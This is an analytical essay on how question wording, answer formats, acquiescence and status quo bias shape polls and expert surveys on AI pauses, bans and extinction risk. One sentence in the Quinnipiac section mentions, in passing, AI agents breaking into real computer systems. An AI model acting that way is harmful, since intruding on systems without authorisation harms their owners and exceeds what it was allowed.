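Data for Progress polled likely voters on a bill that combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban. Only 25% opposed it, according to Common Dreams, but the result doesn't show how many supporters wanted both.

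### Agreeing with opposite statements

Acquiescence can raise support for any policy that people judge by agreeing or disagreeing with a statement. A pollster can detect it by asking the same people about a statement and its opposite. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports results from a survey that did this, a supplement to the Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. It covered 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023. One statement was "I support government regulation that slows down AI development", and another replaced "support" with "oppose".

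Sentience Institute reports that 71% agreed with the first statement and 37% with the second. Both figures leave out people without an opinion. If everyone had answered consistently, the two shares could not have come to more than 100%, but they add up to 108%. Each person either agreed with one statement, agreed with both or agreed with neither, so

share agreeing with both − share agreeing with neither = 71% + 37% − 100% = 8%

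At least 8% therefore agreed with both. If exactly 8% did, 63% agreed only that they supported such regulation and 29% only that they opposed it. If 10% agreed with neither, then 18% agreed with both, and the other two groups shrink to 53% and 19%. The published percentages don't show which is closer to the truth, but the institute has made the data public, so anyone could count the people in each group. The calculation assumes that nearly the same people had an opinion on both statements.

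Support leads opposition by 34 points in either case. People who agree with both statements raise both shares equally, so they don't affect the lead, which makes it a better guide than the 71%.

Another method is to average the results from the two wordings. If 37% agreed that they opposed the regulation, 63% did not, so the estimate of support is (71% + 63%)/2, or 67%. On this estimate, acquiescence added about 4 points to the 71% figure. The mean answers give a similar result. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports means of 4.90 for the supporting statement and 3.40 for the opposing one, on a scale from 1 to 7. Reversing the second scale gives 8 − 3.40, or 4.60, and the average of the two is 4.75, still clearly above the midpoint of 4.

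Some people agreed with both statements for reasons other than a tendency to agree. Neither statement names a specific regulation, so a person might welcome compulsory safety tests but object to a licensing system that only large companies could afford. Bullock and colleagues chose not to make respondents pick one side because they wanted to capture such mixed preferences. Careless answering could also produce this pattern. The 8% therefore measures inconsistent answers, of which acquiescence is one likely cause.

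Most statements in the survey had no opposite version, including one on banning artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans, which 63% supported. If acquiescence had the same effect there, the corrected share would be about 59%, or 55% after removing everyone who would have agreed with both versions. Support would still be above half among people with an opinion, but by a much smaller margin than the reported 63%.

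### The slaughterhouse polls

Polls on animal farming show how much further support can fall. In *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017* (Anthis, 2017), 1,094 US adults rated their agreement with a series of statements. Among those with an opinion, 48.9% supported a ban on factory farming and 47.4% a ban on slaughterhouses. The Sentience Institute, which carried out the survey, was surprised because it had predicted 15% to 42% support for the slaughterhouse ban.

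In the same survey, 97.5% agreed that eating animals is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to do, so nearly everyone who supported closing the slaughterhouses must have agreed with this too. Anthis kept the questions in a fixed order and reversed few of them to avoid confusing people, but acknowledged that both decisions might have been wrong.

Bailey Norwood and Susan Murray doubted the result, but when they tested the same statement, they also found 47% support for the slaughterhouse ban. They then asked the supporters whether they had known that slaughterhouses are where livestock are turned into meat, and that they could not eat meat without them. Of the supporters, 27.1% said no. Not counting them as supporters reduced support to 34%. The true share who misunderstood was probably larger, since it is embarrassing to admit having just endorsed something without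 understanding it.

Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* describes a more thorough test from 2022. The researchers presented the ban as a proposal by members of Congress, explained what slaughterhouses are and gave an argument on each side. People could then support the proposal, oppose it or say they didn't know. In an experiment with 700 people, a randomly chosen half also had to explain their answer. The table compares the results with those from 2017, this time counting people who had no opinion.

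| Format | People | Support | Oppose | No opinion or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree with a statement, 2017 | 1,094 | 43% | 46% | 11% |
| Definition and arguments | 350 | 20% | 63% | 17% |
| Definition, arguments and a request for reasons | 350 | 8% | 75% | 17% |
| Definition, arguments and a request for reasons, larger survey | 2,698 | 16% | 68% | 17% |

Support fell by more than half. Whether asking for reasons contributed to this is less certain. The 8% and 20% are weighted figures with wide margins of error. In the raw data, the shares were 11.5% and 16.5%, a gap of just under two standard errors. The larger survey also asked for reasons, and it found twice as much support as the corresponding group in the experiment. Rethink Priorities suggests that that survey's many other questions about animals may have made people's answers more pro-animal.

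The researchers changed the sample, the definition, the arguments and the answer options together, so we can't tell from the comparison with 2017 which change reduced support. *Can Identity Theory Improve Survey Design* (Britton and Norwood, 2022) reports an experiment that helps to separate these effects. It mainly tested how earlier questions affect answers to later ones, but some people also saw "I support a ban on slaughterhouses" while others saw the same statement with "and will stop eating meat" added. On a rough count of about 1,500 answers, 26% agreed with the short version and 18% with the long one. Among those with an opinion, the shares were about 42% and 24%. Naming the consequence evidently matters, although the longer statement also includes a personal promise, which someone could refuse to make while still wanting the ban.

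Support does not always collapse when a question gives arguments on both sides. In 2021 the Sentience Institute gave an argument for banning all animal farming (reducing harm to humans and animals) and one against (keeping the meat people are used to), and the average answer was still 4.12 on a scale from 1 to 6. Rethink Priorities used less comfortable arguments, that killing animals is wrong and that people have a right to eat meat, though neither pair is the correct one.

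### Would support for AI bans fall as far?

The polls on AI bans share some weaknesses with the slaughterhouse polls. The AIMS supplement used the same kind of statement, beginning "I support", and most people have thought little about either policy. Respondents also don't have to accept any downside. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 83% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, but they could support a pause without agreeing to wait longer for cures. The nearest equivalent of "and will stop eating meat" might be "even if this delays new medical treatments".

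The two cases differ, however, in what people would have to give up. Most Americans eat meat, so closing slaughterhouses would take away something they buy every week, whereas nobody has superintelligence yet. Even a pause on advanced systems could leave current chatbots in place, which matters because 46% of respondents in the institute's survey used AI tools at least weekly. Respondents may also feel less social pressure when asked about AI. People may feel that they ought to oppose cruelty to animals whatever they eat, but no view of AI is so settled that respondents would be ashamed to reject it.

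Pollsters have already made some of the changes that reduced support for the slaughterhouse ban. The new format produced a large majority against that ban, but the AI polls still found more support than opposition for a pause. In the institute's survey, which defined the technology and mentioned both sides, support was just under two-thirds. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, which also gave an opposing view, supporters of a six-month pause outnumbered opponents by two to one.

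Support for a *permanent* ban depends more on the options offered. It was 63% in the AIMS supplement, but only 30% chose "never" in 2025, when respondents could make development conditional on safety. Most of the others chose another form of caution instead of siding with the developers, so this isn't the same kind of collapse. But a campaigner who reads 63% as support for a ban under any circumstances is probably counting many people who would accept less.

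A real vote would add arguments and costs that no survey has reproduced. In November 2022, 48% of voters in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, backed a ban on new slaughterhouses within the city, compared with the 16% who supported a national ban in Rethink Priorities' larger survey. But the campaigners there objected only to having a slaughterhouse nearby. People who vote the same way may want different things, and a ban on AI data centres could attract a similar mix of supporters.

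### Pew and Ipsos

Questions about general attitudes to AI raise the same format problems. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, while 10% were more excited than concerned. In an Ipsos poll from the same year, 42% of Americans thought AI has more benefits than drawbacks and 41% thought the reverse, according to Second Raven.

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. The answers are "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" and "equally concerned and excited". Pew randomizes the order of the first two but always puts "equally" last. In June 2026, 9% of 3,488 adults were more excited, 52% more concerned and 37% equally both. Ipsos instead had people respond to the statement that "products and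 services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks".

Pew's middle answer cannot explain the difference by itself. If Pew had removed it in 2025 and all of the 38% who chose it had sided with excitement, concern would still have led by 50% to 48%. If they had divided equally, concern would have led by 69% to 29%.

The remaining difference must come mostly from what the pollsters asked people to judge. Pew asked about feelings, and people can reasonably worry about something that does more good than harm, such as an operation. Pew also asked about the growing presence of AI in daily life, whereas Ipsos asked about products and services, which people can often choose not to use. When Second Raven repeated the Ipsos statement, only 36% of respondents had considered any effects on society, and these people were much less favourable. Pew's wording may bring such effects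 to mind more often, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Second Raven's own result is a reason for caution. Agreement led disagreement by 30 points, compared with one point in the Ipsos poll. The wording was the same, so the samples or the answer options must have made a considerable difference.

Acquiescence probably raised the favourable share in the Ipsos poll, since agreeing meant praising AI. If the effect was as large as in the AIMS pair, about 4 points would move from agreement to disagreement, leaving 38% agreeing and 45% disagreeing. That would put disagreement ahead, but the result would still be far from Pew's.

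Two polls from early 2026 help show how a middle option affects answers. Blue Rose Research asked people whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about the future development of AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) divides respondents into five groups, from very positive to very negative, with "equally positive and negative" in the centre. The Annenberg shares below are approximate because they come from the sizes of these groups.

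| Poll | What people judged or felt | Favourable | Equally both | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2025 | Benefits and drawbacks of AI products and services | 42% | Not reported | 41% |
| Blue Rose, March 2026 | Optimism or pessimism about AI's development | 44% | Not offered | 41% |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | Very positive to very negative | 20% | 35% | 46% |
| Pew, June 2026 | Excitement or concern about AI in daily life | 9% | 37% | 52% |

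In polls that offered a middle answer, over a third of people chose it. The favourable share was far smaller in those polls than in polls without a middle answer, but the unfavourable share was no smaller. If the middle answer had drawn equally from both camps, both shares would have been smaller. Perhaps many people who call themselves optimists also have serious worries and say so when they can, while people who dislike AI are less ambivalent. The questions differ too much to prove this. For example, "optimistic" is a milder word than "excited".

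The middle option is also ambiguous. "Equally concerned and excited" describes someone with strong mixed feelings, but a person who feels neither has no better answer to choose. Only 1% of Pew's respondents skipped the question, so some of the 37% who chose the middle option may be indifferent. Pew could separate the two groups by adding a "neither concerned nor excited" option.

Asking the same question repeatedly can reveal change, whatever the level of any one result. Between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, the share of Pew's respondents who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% to 52%, while the middle group fell from 46% to 36%. The more concerned share has stayed between 50% and 52% since then. Chance or format can hardly explain the jump. Pew did reword the question after 2021, when it referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", but the new wording was already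 in use before the jump.

### "70% hopeful and 30% worried"

Gallup encountered mixed feelings while preparing a survey for more than 140 countries. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025. The interviewers tested draft questions and explored how people understood them and arrived at their answers. One draft question was whether AI made people feel "more hopeful or more worried" when they thought about the future.

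People had plenty to say, but many resisted choosing between hope and worry. A woman in India described herself as 70% hopeful and 30% worried. Someone in Britain was not personally worried but feared for the jobs of people early in their careers. One South African was proud of using ChatGPT as the 15th employee of his company, uneasy about unemployment in his country and afraid that AI might kill people because it knows their weaknesses. A forced-choice poll would have recorded him as either hopeful or worried.

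The interviews also showed that most people took "AI" to mean chatbots. An abstract definition of AI as computers doing things that usually require human thinking confused them more than it helped. Gallup decided instead to name common uses and specific tools, with examples suited to each country. This should make answers more comparable, but it also ties those answers to today's products. Someone who has just read about writing text and making images may not be thinking of superintelligence.

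The 48 interviews show that a forced choice can discard much of what a person thinks, even when that person has thought carefully about the issue. They are too few to show how common any of these reactions are, and none took place in the United States, where Pew and Ipsos found their contrasting results.

In the final questionnaire, Gallup asks separate yes-or-no questions about whether AI makes people feel happy, sad, worried and so on. The South African could now answer yes to several of them, and researchers could count how many people share his mixture of feelings. But yes-or-no questions bring back the risk of acquiescence, which is harder to detect here than in the AIMS pair because a person can truthfully be both happy and worried but can't consistently support and oppose the same regulation. To find out how many people tend to say yes regardless of the question, Gallup would need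 to include a real opposite, for example by asking a random half of respondents whether they feel *unworried* about AI.

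## Questions about the chance of extinction and the arrival of advanced AI

Whether someone favours a pause, strict rules or rapid development should depend partly on how dangerous they think advanced AI is. Take a person who believes that superintelligence will either bring a benefit *b* or wipe out humanity, a loss *L*, and who puts the chance of extinction at *p*. If they weigh the outcomes by their probabilities, they will want to go ahead when

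(1 − p) × b > p × L, or in other words when p < b / (b + L)

Someone who considers extinction 99 times as bad as the benefit of superintelligence is good would accept at most a 1% risk of extinction. That person would reject superintelligence at a risk of 2% and accept it at a risk of 1 in 30 million. Researchers have obtained both the 2% figure and the 1 in 30 million figure from the same sample of people.

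People's estimates of extinction risk are only loosely connected to their priorities. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Indifference does not explain this gap, because Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024), in *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, found that people in the United States and China wanted society to spend far more on preventing extinction.

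### Percentages and odds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The institute also put some of the questions to 912 college graduates, who according to Williams came largely from the UK and the US. Answering in percentages, the graduates gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

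In a follow-up survey, the institute questioned the same sample in another way. It first showed people ten examples of known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction. The medians were now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. Dividing the old estimates by the new ones gives

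- any cause: 0.05 ÷ (1/15,000,000) = 750,000
- AI: 0.02 ÷ (1/30,000,000) = 600,000

With the second method, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was one-fiftieth of a person's chance of dying by lightning. No other wording effect found in research on AI opinion is close to this size. However, the median for extinction caused by AI remained a similar fraction of the median for extinction from all causes, at two-fifths in the first survey and half in the second.

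One likely cause is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just seen. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, although participants could see that the number came from a wheel. The institute's examples were more informative than a wheel, but they may have had the same effect, since both new medians are close to the odds of a newborn becoming president.

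The original question may also have anchored people's answers. Most percentages people see in everyday life lie between 1 and 99, so 1% or 2% seems a natural way to express "extremely unlikely but possible". Someone who has just read about lightning will express the same feeling with a far smaller number. Entering 1 in 30 million as a percentage would have meant typing 0.0000033.

Asking for a probability as a percentage or as odds could affect the answers even if the question gave no examples. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive a "5% chance" as less risky than "1 in 20". Someone trying to convey a faint risk would therefore give a lower probability in odds than in percentages. The same paper advises against comparing risks using "1 in X" figures with different denominators, which is how the institute presented its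 examples.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

The institute changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so its result can't show how much either contributed. The respondents were also answering for the second time, and may have reconsidered or tried to work out what the researchers wanted. A split ballot would avoid this by asking each person once, in one of six randomly assigned versions:

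| Examples shown first | Answer as a percentage | Answer as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Common events, such as a coin landing tails or a die landing on five | Group 3 | Group 4 |
| Common and rare events, including death by lightning | Group 5 | Group 6 |

The examples would use the same format as the answer, so group 5 would read that the lifetime chance of being killed by lightning is about 0.0003%. If rare examples cause the tiny estimates, groups 5 and 6 should both give them. If the format causes them, groups 2, 4 and 6 should. If both are needed, only group 6 should.

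Some older surveys suggest that people give tiny estimates when the answer options include tiny numbers. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg asked Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, about the chance of extinction within 50 years. They chose from eighteen options, six of them below 1%. The medians ranged from 0.00001% to 1%, and both extremes came from samples of over 200 people who had read the same wording. A median can vary this much under identical wording when nearly half of a sample picks a minute probability and nearly half a substantial one, because the few answers in between then determine it. The means were much steadier, between 11% and 18%.

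Answer options can push estimates up as well. Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley surveyed 2,073 people in four English-speaking countries in 2013. The lowest answer they offered was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", and 24% of respondents put the chance of extinction within a century at 50% or more. When 395 Americans typed in their own percentages in 2018, 13% put it that high.

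The 2018 survey also asked some people how likely humans were to "go extinct" and others how likely humans were to "be wiped out". The answers did not differ significantly. Each version had about 200 respondents and the answers varied widely, so the standard error of the difference in means was about 2.3 percentage points for the 100-year question. The survey could therefore have missed a gap of 4 or 5 points, but not one close to the size of the gap between the Forecasting Research Institute's two methods.

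Asking for percentages does not guarantee consistent results either. The 2018 survey's median for extinction within 100 years was 5%, the same as the institute's median for extinction by 2100. But in an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. The median among the graduates the institute surveyed was 2%.

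Nobody appears to have published an experiment that separates the effect of the format from the effect of the examples. The institute did list *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* among its next steps. Ezra Karger, its research director, said in 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *#200* that most evidence on how to forecast well comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%, and that it may not apply to remote risks.

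### Would experts give such different answers?

In the tournament, which used percentages, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. An institute staff member has argued, in a personal capacity, that the method probably affected both groups less than the public, because most of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities.

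The superforecasters' answers support this to some extent. Many gave very small percentages without prompting, and the highest estimate was 100 billion times the lowest. The percentage format evidently didn't stop people who are comfortable with small numbers from giving them. The AI experts' answers mostly lay between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, so it is harder to tell whether they would have written 1 in 100,000 in a different format.

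The institute did not try the odds method on either group, so there is no direct evidence. The change of method could have a smaller effect than it had on graduates and still have a large one. If the effect were a thousand times smaller on experts, it would divide their estimates by 600 instead of 600,000, and 3% would become 1 in 20,000.

### Concern about AI, and about extinction in general

Questions about concern have given steadier results. In both of YouGov's April 2023 polls on an AI pause, 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The question followed a warning of "profound risks" in the first poll and general questions about extinction in the second. YouGov also did not ask the 10% who said AI could not possibly end humanity how concerned they were.

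Given the size of the second sample, the two results could differ by about 3 points either way through chance, so the changes had little effect in total. They may have partly cancelled out, since removing the warning could have lowered concern while the earlier questions about extinction raised it. YouGov also kept the same answer scale, which was the biggest change in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. The two cases suggest that a change of context has little effect on measured concern about AI, but that numerical estimates depend on the answer format.

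The second YouGov poll contains an odd result of its own. Before naming any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. The figures for particular causes were as follows:

| Possible cause of extinction | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| Pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
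| AI | 46% |
| Act of God | 42% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% |

At least 23% of respondents expressed concern that nuclear weapons will end humanity but not that humanity will end, even though the first concern is a reason for the second. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event to be more likely than a broader one that includes it.

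Support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, offers a fuller explanation. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can bring different amounts of evidence to mind. If s(A) is the support a person can think of for one possibility and s(B) the support for the alternative, then

judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

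Suppose the words "the end of the human race" bring to mind support of 2 for extinction, against 8 for survival. The judged probability of extinction is then 2/10, or 20%. If the words "nuclear weapons" remind the person of warheads, crises and films, and support rises to 4, the judged probability of extinction by nuclear war is 4/12, or 33%. The person judges extinction by nuclear war to be more likely than extinction from any cause because the broader wording didn't mention nuclear weapons. More often, the theory predicts that the judged probabilities of extinction from separate causes will add up to more than the judged probability of extinction overall.

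The theory is about probability, but YouGov measured concern. People may dread nuclear war mainly for the harm it would do short of extinction, and may have expressed that dread when the question named nuclear war. YouGov also always asked the general question first. A pollster could test the explanation by asking a random half of the sample about extinction in general after the list of causes, when all nine would be fresh in respondents' minds.

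AI can also look closer to other threats when people rate each threat separately than when they have to choose one. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 to pick the most likely cause of extinction from a list, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI.

By September 2026, concern seemed to be much higher. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The total of 73% is 27 points higher than in YouGov's 2023 poll. Opinion may well have changed in a period when AI agents were breaking into real computer systems. But YouGov had asked about a much more definite outcome, the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". A threat to survival can pass without anyone dying, and people can believe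 that AI "could potentially" pose one even if they think the chance is very small. The two polls are not enough to determine how much of the increase comes from events and how much from the difference in wording.

The 73% measures worry about extinction, not the share who expect it. In Jain's poll four months earlier, 27% of voters called extinction likely. The worry figure also needs context, because 52% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents.

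### AI researchers on timing

Question wording also considerably changes the answers of people who work on AI, though they might be expected to hold more settled views about it. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals several times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on the group's October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The survey's forecasts are now a historical record, but its experiments on wording are still among the largest with experts.

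In the survey, researchers estimated when various milestones would become feasible. A randomly chosen half gave the number of years until the chance of reaching each milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of reaching it within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone who expects a 50% chance within 20 years would express that same forecast as "20 years" in the first version and "50%" in the second.

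The main milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of it 17 years away, while those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance? (2017)* had found a difference between the two framings in pilot studies and on every timing question in the 2016 survey.

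To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three points. The curve F(t) gives the probability that the person attached to reaching the milestone within t years. They then averaged the curves of all n people,

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and looked for the year in which the average reached 50%. Since they counted both framings equally, the result was 2047, or 24 years from the survey. If they had used only fixed probabilities it would have been about 2040, and with only fixed years about 2057. In the 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues say they do not know which framing is more accurate. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* likewise divided both AI researchers and members of the public between fixed dates and fixed probabilities when asking about the arrival of AI with subjective experience.

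An even larger gap appeared when the survey asked about jobs instead of tasks. "Full automation of labor" meant that machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that can do every task can presumably do any job made up of tasks, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. The combined forecasts put it about seven decades later or more in all three surveys:

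| Survey | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differed. If respondents took both phrases to mean the same thing, the difference is a framing effect, but the questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, they had estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. These questions probably brought obstacles to mind, which in terms of support theory would strengthen the case for a late date. Some respondents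 may also have thought about when employers would actually replace people, despite being told to consider only what was feasible.

Comparisons over time are more reliable because AI Impacts kept its wording almost identical. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, and the forecast for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Even the framing that produced later dates gave 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years from both framings combined in 2022. So researchers did come to expect advanced AI sooner, even if the exact dates are uncertain.

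### AI researchers on extinction

AI Impacts also varied its questions about extinction. Each researcher received one of three versions, all of which referred to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly everyone also divided 100% among the possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, one of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The 2023 results were as follows:

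| What researchers judged | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| An extremely bad outcome, as one of several possible effects | 2,704 | 9.0% | 5% |

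The medians are close together, especially compared with the graduates' answers. Losing control of AI, however, is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the researchers' mean answer was 3.2 points higher for loss of control than for AI advances in general, a difference of 2.7 times the standard error. Support theory would predict something like this, since "inability to control" describes a way extinction could happen, while people asked about "future AI advances" have to think of one themselves.

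The question that listed other outcomes, including extremely good ones, produced the lowest mean. Seeing the alternatives may have made people think of reasons to expect them, and making the answers total 100% left less probability for disaster. Respondents also had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which should have raised their estimates of the risk, if anything.

### The charge of biased framing

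Some AI researchers objected to how AI Impacts had obtained the 5% figure, which made headlines in January 2024. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, criticised the survey for its many questions from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He had declined to take part after reading them. He objected in particular to questions in which respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders concerned about extinction, and Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noted that the survey left out conferences on AI ethics.

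The results address some of these criticisms. The three questions devoted to extinction did not require respondents to assume that such machines would exist, and their medians were no lower than the median for the question that did. The only version that named a mechanism, loss of control, produced the highest estimates, so adding detail to address van Erven's complaint would make the question clearer but might also raise the estimates.

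Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, told Scientific American that it matters whether AI researchers consider extinction a real concern, and that at least one survey should find out. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, she added that the invitation did not mention risk, and that half of the respondents considered everyday problems such as misinformation before being asked about extinction. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. That makes it unlikely that worried volunteers produced the figure, but the wording of the question may still have done so, since it should most affect people who have barely thought about the issue.

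Other biases may work in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)*, a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. It also lists framing effects as a weakness of expert surveys.

### Does 5% mean 5%?

The graduates' answers raise a more basic doubt, because researchers may also express "very unlikely" as 5% when they have to use percentages, and the figure could then stand for a far smaller risk. Grace considers this improbable. Someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% and wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, so an answer of 5 would be hard to explain. Many researchers also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if those answers stood for tiny risks too.

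The 2018 survey of Americans fits her argument. When asked for the percent chance of extinction within 100 years, 20% of people typed 0, 12% typed 1 and only 4% gave a number in between. Some of the zeros and ones were surely rounded, but replacing them all with tiny fractions would leave the median at 5%.

Critics reply that this assumes people have a number in mind and round it. People may instead only feel that extinction is extremely unlikely, and choose a number that seems right next to their earlier answers. Someone who has spent 15 minutes entering 20%, 50% and 80% for other questions could feel that 5% is very low. This matches the last of Tourangeau and Rasinski's four steps, in which people fit a judgement to the available answers.

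Grace's best evidence against this comes from researchers who have thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal". They have presumably come across other rare risks, so if such comparisons reliably shrank people's estimates, theirs should be lower, but they are similar or somewhat higher. People who worry about AI may be more inclined to think about it, though, so this evidence can't replace an experiment. The survey software that assigned researchers to fixed years or fixed probabilities could also assign half of them to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace also notes that, to her knowledge, the odds effect had been seen only once, and that even if it is real, the smaller numbers are not necessarily more accurate.

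### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 and a year later described the results as "coming soon", but none appear to have been published since. More recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public in repeated waves. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the eighth wave covered the arrival of AGI and repeated a summer 2025 question about AI's impact on society by 2040.

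The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has had a wording problem too. In November 2025 the institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI would write prize-worthy novels and outdo any human software engineer. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey (2025)* pointed out that the experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match to reality. An expert could be certain that none of the scenarios would come true as described and still expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid one as the closest. The institute has since corrected its report.

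## Status quo bias, the experience machine and the reversal test

In almost every poll about AI futures, pollsters ask people whether they would like to move away from the world as it is. Some of the caution in the answers could therefore come from status quo bias, the tendency to prefer the present state of affairs, and people might respond the same way to any large change, with or without AI. Researchers can test for this by changing which option they describe as the present one.

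### An inherited portfolio

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students at Boston University and Harvard a questionnaire about personal, business and government decisions. In one question, some students read that they had inherited a large sum from a great-uncle and could put it into a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Others read that the great-uncle had already invested much of the money in one of the four. They could keep his investment or switch, and the taxes and fees for switching were insignificant.

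Municipal bonds attracted 32% of the students who started with a sum of money, 47% of those who had inherited the bonds and 21% of those who had inherited one of the other investments. The last two groups had only 19 and 92 members, so the gap between them is little more than two standard errors. But the pattern recurred. In 46 of the 66 cases that Samuelson and Zeckhauser examined, an option was most popular as the present state, less popular when nothing was, and least popular when a rival was. They summarised the results in two equations:

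share choosing an option that is the present state = 0.17 + 0.83 × neutral share

share choosing it when another option is the present state = 0.83 × neutral share

The neutral share is an option's support when no option is the present state. In these equations, being the present state makes a difference of 17 percentage points to an option's support, however popular the option is. If two options would each get half the votes when neither is the present state, making one of them the present state would give it about 59% and the other about 41%.

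*Revisiting status quo bias* reports a replication of four of these decisions with two American samples of 311 and 316 people. The bias reappeared in three, including the portfolio decision, but there was little sign of it in the choice of car colour.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also measured the effect in rent. They asked students to imagine heading a consulting firm. Some were in an older building and said how much more rent they would pay to move to a newer, better-located one. Others were already in the newer building and said how much less rent they would need to move to the older one. In both cases, the new landlord would cover moving costs. Someone willing to pay 10% more for the newer building should want a cut of about 9% to leave it, since 0.10/1.10 is about 0.09. On this common scale, the students moving in valued the newer building at 10.1% of the rent on average, and those moving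 out at 22.4%.

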